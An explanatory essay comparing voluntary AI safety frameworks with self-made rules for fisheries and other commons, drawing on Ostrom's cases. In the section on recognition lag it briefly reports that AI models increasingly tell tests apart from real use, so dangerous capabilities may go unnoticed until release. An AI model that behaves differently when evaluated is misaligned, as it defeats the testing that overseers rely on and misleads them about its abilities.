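# Can voluntary AI safety norms keep pace with fast-changing capabilities?

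## What it means for a safety norm to keep pace

A voluntary safety norm is a safety rule that people or companies adopt for themselves and can change or drop without breaking the law. Much of the governance of the most dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems, relies on such norms. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, write policies for their own conduct, sign joint pledges and meet in industry forums. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these practices into law, but most remain voluntary.

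A norm keeps pace if the protection it gives grows in proportion to the hazard. The history of AI alone offers little evidence on whether voluntary norms can do this. An early example, the Responsible Scaling Policy of the frontier developer Anthropic, dates only from September 2023. Fishing villages, irrigation associations and herding communities have made their own rules for far longer, under competition and in changing conditions, and researchers have studied at length which of those rules lasted.

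### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

Most of that research concerns common-pool resources, such as fisheries, groundwater basins and irrigation systems. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) defines these as resources where keeping people out is costly and whatever one user takes is no longer available to others. Without effective rules, users tend to take too much and put too little into upkeep.

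The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) that herders who share an open pasture will inevitably overgraze it. A herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain, while all the herders share the damage from overgrazing. Suppose there are ten herders, and an extra sheep earns its owner 1 unit but does 3 units of damage to the grass. The owner bears a tenth of the damage and comes out 0.7 ahead, while the ten together lose 2. Every herder has the same incentive, so the flock grows until the pasture fails. "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," Hardin concluded. He saw state control and private ownership as the only ways out.

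Hardin's argument is valid for the pasture he described, but that pasture had no rules. Anderies and Janssen (2013), in a textbook on the governance of shared resources, point out that the commons of medieval Europe did have rules, which the community made and enforced, and that Hardin should have called his essay the tragedy of open access. Hardin later narrowed his claim, specifying in Econlib's encyclopedia entry *The Tragedy of the Commons* that an "unmanaged commons" ends in ruin.

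The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades collecting cases in which users managed a shared resource themselves. She and her co-authors wrote that tragedies of the commons are "real, but not inevitable". One of their examples is a grassland that spans parts of Russia, China and Mongolia. Russia had put its herders into state collectives with permanent settlements. China did the same and later divided the pasture among households. Mongolia let herders keep their group ownership and seasonal moves. Satellite images showed that about three-quarters of the Russian pasture had degraded, compared with more than a third of the Chinese and a tenth of the Mongolian. But the three countries differ in more than land tenure, and the images cannot separate the causes.

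Their figures from Nepal are better controlled. They cover 97 farmer-owned irrigation systems and 21 government-owned ones. Many of the government's systems had modern concrete and steel works. At the far end of the channels, where water is scarcest, farmers' systems reached a cropping intensity of 237%, compared with 182% for the government's (100% means that all the land is in full use for one season). Government ownership was still associated with less water at the far end after the researchers accounted for system size, the slope of the land, differences in farmers' incomes and other sources of water.

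Hardin's herders never talk to one another. In experiments and field studies where people can talk, punish cheats or make new rules, many of them cooperate so long as they trust that others will too. Ostrom called the result self-organisation. When users make, monitor and enforce the rules for a shared resource themselves, this is community-based governance, and she found eight features, the design principles, in the cases that had lasted for generations. Under the names that Anderies and Janssen give them, they are:

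1. Well-defined boundaries: everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. Proportional equivalence between benefits and costs: those who take more contribute more, under rules that suit local conditions.
3. Collective-choice arrangements: most of the people a rule affects can take part in changing it.
4. Monitoring: users, or people who answer to them, check both the resource and one another's conduct.
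5. Graduated sanctions: a first offence brings a light penalty and repeated offences bring heavier ones.
6. Conflict-resolution mechanisms: users can settle disputes cheaply and close to home.
7. Minimal recognition of rights: the government lets users make their own rules.
8. Nested enterprises: in a large system, small groups govern their own part within a larger organisation.

Only the third of the eight principles deals directly with how a community revises its rules, and none sets a speed for doing so, though speed matters. Anderies and Janssen put rapid change from outside first in their list of threats to shared resources. Ostrom and colleagues wrote in 1999 that growth and new technology push people past environmental thresholds before they know it, and that learning by doing gets harder as past lessons apply less and less.

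### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

A frontier developer's closest equivalent to a rulebook is its safety framework, a published policy on how it will test for and manage catastrophic risks from its models. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025.

Many frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Each threshold comes with an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model crosses the threshold, stated safeguards will be in place or work will stop.

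One example of this if-then pattern is from September 2026, when OpenAI announced that its new model, *GPT-6 Astra*, had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Expert testers who ran Astra without its usual safeguards found that it could exploit previously unknown flaws to run its own code inside hardened web browsers. This met the "if" condition. For the "then", OpenAI strengthened its protections against misuse, added monitoring that can halt a task when the model appears to exceed its authority, and trained the public version to refuse requests for working demonstrations of an attack. It first released the model to a limited set of organisations.

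Rules based on capability thresholds are an attempt to keep pace. A threshold applies whenever a model reaches it, while a rule tied to a fixed date or a fixed list of models soon becomes outdated. But the developer must have set the threshold for the right danger, notice when a model crosses it, and have the safeguards ready.

### Where the time goes

Delay between a change in the world and a change in conduct has three parts, each with its own causes.

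Recognition lag is the time between a change and the rule-makers noticing it. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate how long this lag might be for AI progress as a whole. They combined 38 benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) into one scale of capability, then simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of progress. With moderate noise in the data, their method took two to three months to detect the change. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where nothing had changed, so a cautious rule-maker would want to wait longer. Bengio and colleagues note a further difficulty with individual models, which now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could escape notice until after release.

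Decision lag is the time between noticing a change and revising the rule. Some of it comes from what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": rule-makers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for firm evidence leaves people exposed in the meantime. Bargaining adds to the lag. According to Ostrom and colleagues, users of a shared resource will negotiate a new rule only if they expect its benefits to outweigh the burden of negotiating it. Agreement is harder to reach when the resource is large and the users' interests diverge. Where everyone must consent, as with treaties, a single party can hold out for special terms.

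Implementation lag is the time it takes for practice to match a revised rule. A village that bans fine-meshed nets must wait for its crews to buy nets with wider mesh. A developer that decides to protect its models from more capable thieves has to hire people and rebuild its networks.

If-then commitments mainly shorten decision lag. The developer has decided in advance what it will do if a model crosses a capability threshold, so in principle little remains to debate when one does. These commitments do not shorten recognition lag, and they shorten implementation lag only if the developer starts building the safeguards early.

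### The arithmetic of review

A simple formula shows why the speed of the governed activity matters so much. Let the activity grow by a factor *g* each year, and let the rule-makers review the rule every *T* years. By the next review the activity has reached

*g*<sup>*T*</sup>

times the level that the rule-makers had in view when they wrote it.

For AI, one candidate for *g* is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, which is the reduction in computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. Ho and colleagues estimate this gain at about sixfold a year. They first compared models of different sizes that Meta had built using the same recipe, to measure how much capability extra computing power adds. They then attributed the rest of the yearly improvement in leading models to better methods. The estimate is rough because they had only three such families of models to work from,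 and the results ranged from no gain to fiftyfold.

With *g* at 6, the gap grows to a factor of 6 between yearly reviews and about 2.4 between half-yearly ones. Suppose a rule covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A year later, a developer could match the capability of a model at that threshold with a sixth of the computing power, and the rule would not cover the new model.

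A fishing fleet's power to catch fish might grow by 2.5% a year as crews buy better engines and sonar, which is close to the rates fisheries scientists have measured. After ten years without a review, the factor would be about 1.3. In the sixfold case, rule-makers would have to meet roughly every seven weeks to keep the factor from exceeding that.

The catching power of boats and the computing power used to train a model are different kinds of quantity, and neither measures harm. Only their rates of growth are comparable. A 1.3-fold increase in catching power can ruin a fish stock already near its limit, while a sixfold increase in training compute may do no harm if the models are far from dangerous.

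The formula also understates how far rules fall behind, because it counts only the time up to the review. If the new rule takes another *L* years to agree and put into practice, the old conduct continues until *T* + *L*. With a yearly review followed by six months of delay, the result is 6 to the power 1.5, or nearly 15.

### Fourteen months of one benchmark

A single test, FrontierMath, makes the sixfold yearly pace easier to see. It is a set of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In 2025, as models improved on its first three tiers, Epoch added a fourth. Professors and postdoctoral researchers each spent weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into a problem that a computer could mark. Epoch wrote at the time that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

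The best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 was about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). A few days later, Wolf (2025) put it at 6.3% in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, with most leading models at zero. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem no model had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

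Those scores come from two versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The correction does not explain the rise, much of which came earlier. On the original problems, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 19% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*) and GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems, which might raise suspicion, but GPT-5.4 Pro scored higher on the problems Epoch had withheld (55%) than on those OpenAI could access (25%).

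Although advanced mathematics is not a catastrophic risk, the episode bears on safety frameworks because developers use benchmarks to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and a benchmark cannot measure further improvement once models score close to 100%. This has already happened in cybersecurity. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, where OpenAI's previous model had scored 78.5%. OpenAI also built a new version from flaws of the preceding three months, partly to ensure that the models had not seen them before. On that version, Astra scored 39.0%, about seven times the previous model's 5.5% and a much larger relative difference than on the original test.

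### Stale rules and loosened rules

Frequent review fixes only one of the two ways a norm can fall behind. A rule becomes outdated when circumstances change but its text does not. Suppose a village limits each boat to a hundred lobster traps, and crews then buy faster winches that let them bring in twice the catch with the same number of traps. The catch has doubled even though nobody has broken or changed the rule.

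Revision can also weaken a rule. Suppose the same village meets every month and raises the limit each time a neighbouring village does. Its decision lag is very short and its rules are always current, but the lobsters are no better protected. A frontier developer does the equivalent when it revises its safety framework to drop a test or safeguard that has become expensive.

Whether a developer has loosened a safety rule can be checked by comparing what the old and new texts would require for a model with the same abilities. If the new text requires less, the developer has loosened the rule. The number of revisions and the date of the latest one are not enough to establish that a developer is keeping pace, since each revision could have loosened the rule.

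Loosening a safety norm is sometimes justified. The first version of a safeguard may turn out to have no effect, or a danger may prove smaller than people feared, and a developer that could never relax a rule would have good reason to write weak rules from the start. Judging whether a norm has kept pace therefore also requires looking at why it was loosened. New evidence about the hazard is a different kind of reason from a rival's release date. A developer that drops a costly safeguard keeps all the savings but shares the added risk with everyone else, like Hardin's herder who adds one more animal to a shared pasture.

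Voluntary norms are especially easy to weaken, for the same reason that they can be quick to adapt. A company can tighten or relax its own framework within a week without anyone's permission.

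## Fishing communities whose rules were overtaken

Rules for a shared resource can fail even when its users know what is going wrong. Ostrom (1990) gave one chapter of *Governing the Commons*, a book mostly about successes, to failed and fragile cases. She used other scholars' fieldwork to ask what had kept users from agreeing on new rules or enforcing old ones. Two of the failed cases, the fisheries at Mawelle in Sri Lanka and Bodrum in Turkey, had worked until prices, people or boats changed.

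### Too many nets at Mawelle

Mawelle is a village of about 300 fishers at the southern tip of Sri Lanka. Most of them worked with beach seines, half-mile nets that take at least eight men to haul ashore. A net cost about three times a household's yearly income and lasted five years. In the peak weeks of September or October, it could bring in a ton of fish in one haul.

The beach has room for two nets at a time, one on the harbour side and one on the rock side. The harbour side gives the biggest hauls and the rock side the steadier ones, and the first haul of the day is usually the largest and fetches the best price. To share these chances, the villagers gave every net a place in a fixed order. A net began on the harbour side, going out after the net ahead of it, and moved up the order until it had the dawn haul there. Next it had the dawn haul on the rock side. After that it could fish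 from the rock side later in the day, once the net behind it had taken its turn. Paul Alexander, whose fieldwork Ostrom relied on, spent two years in Mawelle and saw no disputes over the sequence, although there were three murders and seventeen assaults causing serious injuries in the village during his stay.

The rotation shared out the good hauls, but it did not limit the number of nets. With about 20 nets, every owner earned a similar and decent income. Each net had eight shares, normally one for each man who hauled it, and fathers left their shares to their sons. Between 1901 and 1931 the population grew by 70%, and the sons needed shares of their own.

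Alexander calculated the incentive to add nets. Twenty nets make 160 shares, so a man with one share gets 1/160 of the yearly catch. If his two sons inherit it jointly, each gets 1/320. If one son inherits the share and the other helps build a 21st net, there are 168 shares and each son gets 1/168. The family's combined portion nearly doubles, while every other shareholder's falls by about 5%. Hardin's herders face the same incentive when deciding whether to add an animal.

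In 1933 the colonial government registered the 32 nets then in use at Mawelle and capped the number at 32, but nobody enforced the cap. In the early 1940s a new road, an ice factory and a fish sales union connected the village to buyers of fresh fish, and prices rose fourfold between 1938 and 1941. By 1945 there were 71 nets. Adding another share by then reduced the total return, yet the price of a share kept rising for two more decades.

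Villagers petitioned the government's local agent to enforce the limit on nets in 1940, 1942 and 1945. He agreed in 1946, after the three largest shareholders, who had opposed the limit, changed sides. The new limit was 77 nets, and it largely worked. Over the next two decades, entrepreneurs who offered officials large enough inducements added only seven more.

In 1964 an entrepreneur named David Mahattea could not find enough shares to buy, so he asked the local member of parliament for permission to build new nets. The district revenue officer objected that there were already too many. On registration day, four of Mahattea's men turned up with nets borrowed from a nearby village, and after much conflict the officer registered them. A rival faction leader then backed the opposition's candidate, who had promised him nets too and won the next election. Together the two factions added 24 nets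 to the existing 84.

The other fishers used the launching order to keep the newcomers off the water. Net 85 could go out only after net 84, and one family owned shares in both net 84 and net 1. When net 84's turn came, the family left it on the beach and launched net 1, which restarted the order and skipped all the new nets. This worked twice. In 1966 crews launched net 1 and net 85 at the same moment and fought at sea, and three jeep-loads of armed police arrived in time to prevent a riot. The police stayed for weeks to make sure that the new nets got their turns. The national government froze the number of nets at 108 only after that.

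By 1971 the village had about 100 nets but could have made good use of only 20 to 30, and the average net was used seven times a year. A poor man with one share made a profit only when his net's turn fell in the peak season, about one year in three. Many such men sold their shares to owners who hired labourers.

The fishers knew what extra nets would do and were petitioning before the boom peaked, so recognition lag was not the problem. But the 1933 law had written their rotation into national rules, which took away their right to revise it just before the market changed and left them dependent on distant officials. The implementation lag on the cap was thirteen years, and the number of nets more than doubled in that time. In 1964 and 1965, politicians loosened a limit in return for support, even though it still suited the fishery and most of the people it protected opposed the change, so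 this failure was not due to lag.

### New kinds of boat at Bodrum and Izmir

Bodrum, on Turkey's Aegean coast, had a successful inshore fishery until the 1970s. The government then encouraged some local fishers to build larger trawlers and rarely enforced the law requiring trawlers to stay three miles offshore. The first trawlers were profitable and drew in others, until the fleet earned less than it spent. The total catch stayed about the same, but each unit of fishing effort brought in far less. Economists call this rent dissipation, meaning that extra competitors use up the profit a resource could have yielded. A tourist boom also added charter boats and part-time fishers.

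By 1983 about 400 fishers were working from Bodrum, and Ostrom lists six groups with different interests, from small-boat fishermen to spear-fishers with sponge licences who sold fish on the side. During the 1970s a cooperative had tried to mediate between the small-boat fishermen, the trawler operators and the newcomers, but it no longer existed by 1983.

The Bay of Izmir, farther north, reached a similar state even though the coast guard kept trawlers out. It had about 1,800 fishers, a city of more than a million people who wanted fresh fish, and several cooperatives that each represented a different group. There were no rules for dividing up the fish or limiting crowding.

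On Turkey's southern coast, the fishers of Alanya had agreed on a system for assigning fishing spots. Ostrom attributed the difference to a combination of causes. Alanya had about 100 fishers, who used the same gear and expected to keep fishing there for years. In Bodrum and Izmir the groups were larger, and some members lived elsewhere and had less reason to care about the future. They also used different gear, so almost any limit would have favoured one group over another. A ban on trawling, for example, would take away a trawler owner's livelihood without restricting fishers with small boats. Turkey offered no easy way to settle such conflicts or make an agreement binding. The law required licences but didn't limit their number, and the ministry in charge employed nobody to enforce its rules.

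Bodrum's small-boat fishers were angry about the trawlers from early on, so here too they recognized the problem quickly. But they never agreed on a remedy. The arrival of new kinds of users had created the problem and also made it harder to agree on how to fix it.

The comparison with Alanya is weaker than it looks. Ostrom classed Alanya's rules as fragile because they did not limit who could fish and the village had no regular forum for changing them. Alanya may have succeeded partly because, unlike Bodrum, it had not yet drawn enough newcomers to threaten the fishery.

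Having a place to bargain doesn't guarantee a limit on use either. People who pumped groundwater in California's Mojave Desert had courts, elections and a special water agency. In 1964 that agency called over-pumping of the river's basins an "unquestionable fact", but a state department reported the same year that two of the large sub-basins were not over-pumped. The agency began a lawsuit over water rights in 1966, treating the whole region as one basin with one problem, and had to suspend it in 1974 after bitter local politics. Every agency later documented the over-pumping, but there was still no limit on pumping when Ostrom wrote.

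### Sea urchins and roving bandits

At Mawelle and Bodrum the resource stayed in one place, and the fishers mostly did too. A buyer who can go elsewhere has less reason to care whether a stock lasts. Berkes, Hughes and colleagues (2006) argued in *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources* that such buyers and the fishers who supply them can empty a stock faster than regulators can respond. Their "roving bandits" do more damage as harvesting and transport improve, according to the University of Maine's *Report Examines Threat of “Roving Bandits” to Local Fisheries*.

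Sea urchin fisheries are a clear case. Japanese diners prize urchin roe, and Japan's own urchin fishery collapsed in the mid-1970s. *Competition, cooperation, and learning in the marine commons*, by Johnson, Wilson and colleagues, reproduces the order in which harvests then rose and fell elsewhere, starting with Korea, then Washington and Oregon, Baja California, California, Chile, Alaska and British Columbia, Russia, and finally the Atlantic coast from Maine to New Brunswick.

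The buyers reached Maine in 1987. The state had recorded no urchin landings in the two previous years. Fishers landed 1.4 million pounds in 1987 and about 42 million in 1993, an average rise of roughly 76% a year. Harvesting started near Portland, where the first buyers were, and moved east along the coast as each county's stock ran down.

Maine introduced its first rule for urchin fishing, a permit requirement, in 1992, five years into the boom. An activity that grows 76% a year grows about seventeenfold in five years. In 1993, as landings peaked, the state added a minimum size and a summer closure. It stopped issuing new licences in 1994, when nearly 3,000 people already held one. A council of fishers and scientists began advising on the rules only in 1996, when landings had fallen to 25.8 million pounds. In 2009 landings were 1.45 million pounds, about 97% below the peak, and western Maine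 had almost no urchins worth fishing for.

Part of the delay came from misleading early signs, which made the problem hard to recognize. When the boom began, urchins were so crowded that they had stripped the seabed of kelp and were starving, which made their roe poor. As divers thinned them out, the survivors ate better and their quality improved. The fishery's income kept growing until 1995, two years after the catch had started to fall, so a diver who judged by his earnings would have seen little wrong.

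McCay (2002), in *Emergence of Institutions for the Commons*, describes how people who use a resource can honestly misread its decline. When the Miskito of Nicaragua began to hunt sea turtles commercially and their catches fell, they concluded that the turtles had gone elsewhere, which was a reasonable guess since turtles migrate. McCay also notes that people may see the damage and carry on if a new source of income arrives before anyone can make rules for it. Some of Maine's urchin fishers did this. One told Johnson and colleagues that others had said they would clean the place out and move on.

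Berkes and colleagues warn that small local stocks may be gone before anyone notices a problem, so restraints have to exist before the stocks are at risk. If-then commitments in AI rest on the same reasoning.

Johnson and colleagues doubt that earlier rules of the same kind would have saved the urchins. The council's first seasons allowed 150 fishing days in the west and 170 in the east. Maine kept tightening its limits after 1996, and the seasons later fell to 10 and 45 days, but the decline continued. When divers take the urchins feeding at the top of a rocky ledge, others move up from deeper water and fatten within a month or two, so a diver who picks selectively can return for more. But no diver could keep others off a ledge, so someone else was likely to take any urchins he left behind. Dividing the fishery into two management zones, each more than a hundred miles long, did not change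 this.

Their account rests on long interviews with four fishermen, a buyer and two government scientists, along with the researchers' own experience of the coast, so it is better evidence of how divers thought than of how much each cause contributed. Another, simpler explanation is that Maine limited days, sizes and licences but never the total catch, and fishers can often increase their catch within such limits.

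### When each boat catches more

The share of a stock that a fleet removes in a year is roughly

*F* = *q* × *f*

where *f* is fishing effort, such as the number of boats or days at sea, and *q* is catchability, the share that one unit of effort removes. Many rules limit *f*. Better engines, nets, sonar and satellite positioning raise *q*, usually by a little each year, and fisheries scientists call this technological creep.

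Several groups have measured how much technology increases fishing power each year. Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly pooled 51 case studies with data from 1860 to 2011, according to The Ubyssey's *'Technological creep' in fishing technology presents resource management challenge*. Their university, UBC in Canada, gives their 2019 result as about 2% a year. *Technological development in fisheries management*, a review of new gear, engines and electronics, found an average of 3.2%. Rousseau, Blanchard and colleagues (2024), in *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017*, calculated how much catch per unit of effort had risen beyond what changes in the amount of fish could explain. They found an average of 3.5%, with much faster growth in small-scale fleets than in industrial ones.

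For a fleet capped at 100 boats, the last column below shows how many boats of the original kind would match the fleet's catching power after 20 years at each rate.

| Estimate | Growth a year | Years to double | 100 boats after 20 years equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rousseau and colleagues, industrial fleets | 1.4% | 50 | 132 |
| Palomares and Pauly | 2% | 35 | 149 |
| *Technological development in fisheries management* | 3.2% | 22 | 188 |
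| Rousseau and colleagues, all fleets | 3.5% | 20 | 199 |
| Rousseau and colleagues, small-scale fleets | 5% | 14 | 265 |

If each boat's catching power grows by 3.2% a year, a community with 100 boats would have to retire about 3% of its fleet each year to keep total catching power constant, leaving 53 boats after 20 years. The high figure for small-scale fleets matters because most fisheries that make their own rules are small. A cap that stays at 100 boats becomes looser every year without a vote, and a fixed limit on the computing power used to train AI models loosens much faster.

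Fleets can get around a cap on boats in other ways besides creep. FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, divides a fleet's capacity into the number of vessels, their size, their technical efficiency and the time they can spend fishing. A cap on the number of vessels leaves owners free to increase the other three. *How technical change has boosted fish aggregation device productivity*, a study of French tuna boats in the Indian Ocean, adds that subsidies and private investment in modern vessels can undo programmes meant to shrink a fleet.

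Expecting a limit on entry can lead more people to enter. When Canada began licensing fishers on its east coast in the 1970s, many people who were not fishing took out licences in case the government later stopped issuing them. Ostrom cites figures for Newfoundland, where the number of registered fishers rose from 15,351 in 1974 to 35,080 in 1980, though by one estimate only 11,197 people were fishing. A freeze at that point would still have allowed the number of people fishing to triple.

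Creep also lengthens recognition lag. Managers often judge a stock by the catch per trap or per day. If traps improve by 3.2% a year and the catch per trap stays level for 20 years, the stock has fallen by nearly half, even though the recorded catch rate hasn't changed. *Technological creep masks continued decline in a lobster (Homarus gammarus) fishery* documents something close to this over a century of data. In the 1980s fishers adopted wooden traps with an inner chamber, which kept more of the lobsters that entered and held a higher proportion of large ones. Managers could have mistaken the larger lobsters in the catch for a sign that the stock was healthier.

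Both managers and scientists tend to leave creep out. According to UBC, Pauly blames short studies that count boats and crew but ignore what new equipment lets them do. At 2% a year, the change within a three-year study is small enough to miss.

### Cases chosen for how they ended

The record from Mawelle is detailed enough to trace the cause of failure step by step, including who added which nets, in what year, and which official let them. Most villages on that coast had similar share systems, and Ostrom reports that those closer to market towns got into the same trouble earlier. This is as one would expect if access to buyers drove the rush for nets, though the comparison is only a rough check. In most of those villages, a single entrepreneur eventually bought up the shares and ran the nets as one firm.

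Such cases are poor evidence of how often rules fail, because Ostrom picked hers for having gone wrong or looking likely to. Much of the other research leans the opposite way. Agrawal (2002), in *Common Resources and Institutional Sustainability*, observes that researchers who study a single case tend to pick a success. He counts perhaps 35 factors that researchers have called critical to lasting management of a commons, and warns that many findings may hold only for the cases in the sample. With so many possible causes and so few cases, researchers can find an explanation to fit almost any failure. At Mawelle, the population, the road, fish prices, the law and party politics all changed within about 60 years, and researchers cannot tell from a single village which of these changes would have been enough to make the rules fail.

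When Ostrom compared her cases, none of the clear failures met more than three of her eight design principles, while the lasting institutions met nearly all of them. She acknowledged that the lasting institutions from which she had derived the principles were bound to fit them. The failures were a fairer test, but she already knew how each had ended when she scored them, and she called her set of cases limited.

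The urchin sequence is less open to this objection because it covers nine regions of the world. But urchins hardly move, live in shallow water and sell at a high price, so they are among the easiest sea animals to strip from a coast. To estimate fairly how often self-made rules survive a shock, researchers would need to select communities without regard to the outcome.

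## Communities that adapted, and tests across many cases

Maine's lobster fishers work the same coast where divers depleted the urchins, and for decades their catches rose. *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, 2003) contrasts them with the state's inshore fishers of cod and other groundfish. Officials set the groundfish rules from above, using models that fishers did not believe. Many fishers ignored the rules and resisted tighter ones, and the stock declined. Lobster fishers did much to shape the state's lobster rules, and nearly all of them complied.

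### Harbour territories and notched tails

A state licence allows its holder to catch lobsters, but by custom only a harbour's own crews set traps in the waters near it. The anthropologist James Acheson, whose fieldwork Dietz and colleagues drew on, called these crews harbour gangs. Their territories have no legal standing. An intruder may first find a warning knot tied around his buoy, and if he stays, someone cuts his traps loose.

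When fishers rowed or sailed, a gang could work a small territory and defend its borders. With motors and larger boats, crews went farther from home, where borders were harder to guard, and neighbouring gangs came to share much of the water. Sharp borders survived mainly around some of the islands.

The conservation rules developed alongside the territories. A fisher who catches a female carrying eggs cuts a notch in her tail and puts her back, and state law protects her from then on, even when she has no eggs. In 1933, during a long slump in catches, Maine added to its minimum legal size a maximum that protects the largest breeders. Since the late 1970s, traps have needed a vent that lets small lobsters escape.

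The state provided wardens, courts and, in 1995, a way to revise the rules. A new law divided the coast into seven zones, each with a council elected by licence holders. A two-thirds vote in a zone can lower the number of traps each fisher may set. Fishers had been adding traps for years as better gear let them haul more in a day, and the zones gave them a direct way to limit this technological creep.

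Rising catches are weak evidence that the rules worked. Dietz and colleagues thought the rules had probably saved the fishery from destruction but had not caused the steep rise in landings after 1986. Restraint is also easier when the stock is growing, so the rules faced a harder test when it began to shrink.

### Warming water

Maine's landings peaked at 132.6 million pounds in 2016 and had fallen by about 40% by 2025, according to the Sun Journal. Part of the latest drop was economic. Fishers made over 21,000 fewer trips in 2025 than in 2024, and the state's fisheries commissioner, Carl Wilson, told Newsday that inflation, tariffs and a late start to the season had all contributed. But the stock has also shrunk. The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission, through which the states manage lobster together, announced in *American Lobster Benchmark Stock Assessment Finds GOM/GBK Stock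 Not Depleted* (2025) that lobsters in the Gulf of Maine and on neighbouring Georges Bank had declined 34% since 2018. According to the Maine Lobstermen's Community Alliance's *Lobster Stock Assessment Finds Abundance Down, Fishery Strong*, the assessment named water temperature as the "primary influence" on how many lobsters there are and where they live.

Fishing limits can do little to protect lobsters from warming water. The Associated Press reported that warming off southern New England has made it hard for lobsters to grow and reproduce. The southern stock is at record lows even though fishers are not taking too many.

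Maine's managers can spot problems early because lobsters take several years to reach legal size. State scientists now survey them with trawls, special traps and divers. In March 2026 they told a fishers' meeting that larvae, juveniles and lobsters just under the legal size were all in decline (Groening, 2026, *DMR scientists share data at Forum*). That October, a University of Maine study found 80% fewer baby lobsters along the middle of the coast (Leonard, 2026, *Decline in baby Maine lobsters is warning to the fishery, study finds*). The Gulf of Maine was slightly cooler in 2024 and 2025, but federal scientists expect the warming to resume (Erdenesanaa, 2026, *NOAA report finds Gulf of Maine warming slowed for now*).

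Acting on the warning has proved harder. In 2023 the commission adopted what amounts to an if-then commitment to raise the minimum legal size by a sixteenth of an inch if surveys showed a 35% fall in young lobsters from their 2016–2018 level. Within months the surveys showed a 39% fall. Fishers objected that they would lose catch while Canadian boats went on selling the smaller lobsters. The commission postponed the increase twice and repealed it in 2025, before it took effect.

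The 2025 assessment then found that overfishing was occurring. Industry groups disputed this, according to National Fisherman, and said the assessment exaggerated fishing's role in the decline. Wilson said in the Maine Department of Marine Resources' *Statement from DMR Commissioner on ASMFC American Lobster Benchmark Stock Assessment* that overfishing was "technically occurring", but at a level that had not led the managers to act immediately. The recognition lag in this fishery is now short, but the decision lag is still long, even though the managers had tried to remove it in advance.

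### A race between rules and conditions

Dietz and colleagues compared the governing of a commons to a coevolutionary race, like the one in which predators get faster and so do their prey. As new technology and markets increase the damage that users can do, and users find ways around the rules, the rules have to evolve too. This is easier, they argued, under five conditions:

1. People can monitor the resource and its use cheaply, and can check and understand the information.
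2. The resource, the number of users, technology, and economic and social conditions change at a moderate rate.
3. Users meet often and know one another well, which builds trust and makes rules cheaper to enforce.
4. Users can keep outsiders away at fairly low cost.
5. Users support monitoring and enforcement.

They gave no figure for a moderate rate of change and noted that few places meet all five conditions. Maine's lobster fishery came close for a long time. Anyone can see a buoy, the crews of a harbour know one another, and they keep strangers out. Warming ended the second condition, a moderate rate of change, and left the others largely in place.

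Where conditions are worse, Dietz and colleagues proposed starting with better information. Canada's northern cod collapsed after the government set generous catch limits. Government scientists had treated several distinct populations as one and tuned their estimates to the catches of offshore fleets. Inshore fishers were landing smaller and smaller fish and doubted the estimates, but the scientists gave their evidence little weight. Dietz and colleagues recommended structured discussion among scientists, resource users and the public, partly so that such warnings reach whoever sets the limit.

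They also wanted rules to be provisional because, they wrote, fixed rules put too much confidence in what people know at the time. Their model was a 1994 American negotiation over the by-products of disinfecting drinking water. The parties agreed on an interim rule, on what new data to collect, and on reconsidering the rule once they had the data.

They also advised nesting institutions in several layers and mixing different kinds, such as markets, government regulation and self-government, because people find it harder to evade many sorts of rule than one. They were cautious about purely voluntary measures, which seemed to work when early volunteers gained an advantage over those who held back, and when other policies also gave people a reason to comply.

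Ostrom (1999), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, gave a further reason to prefer many small rule-makers. Fisheries scientists tend to want uniform rules for a whole coast, because a lobster protected in one zone may walk into another where someone can legally catch it. Ostrom replied that every rule change is an experiment that may fail, because nobody can know beforehand whether it will be an improvement. Many communities searching at once are more likely to find a good rule than a single authority is. If any new rule has an even chance of failing, a uniform rule for the Maine coast would fail half the time, but seven different rules, one in each of its zones, would all fail only once in 128 times.

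That calculation assumes the failures are independent and the other zones will copy whatever works. Warming water reaches all the zones, so their rules could easily fail together. Ostrom recognised that isolated communities are also poor at settling disputes with one another and at producing science, so she favoured overlapping local and larger bodies.

### What reviews of many cases found

Comparing many communities gives a better idea of which features go with success than studying a single history. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, gathered 91 studies relevant to Ostrom's eight design principles. From the detailed ones they took 77 cases and recorded whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. They split three principles in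 two. The table gives the share of cases that succeeded with and without each feature, calculated from their counts.

| Feature | Succeeded with it | Succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | 31 of 39 (79%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |
| Clear boundaries of the resource | 22 of 31 (71%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 25 (80%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
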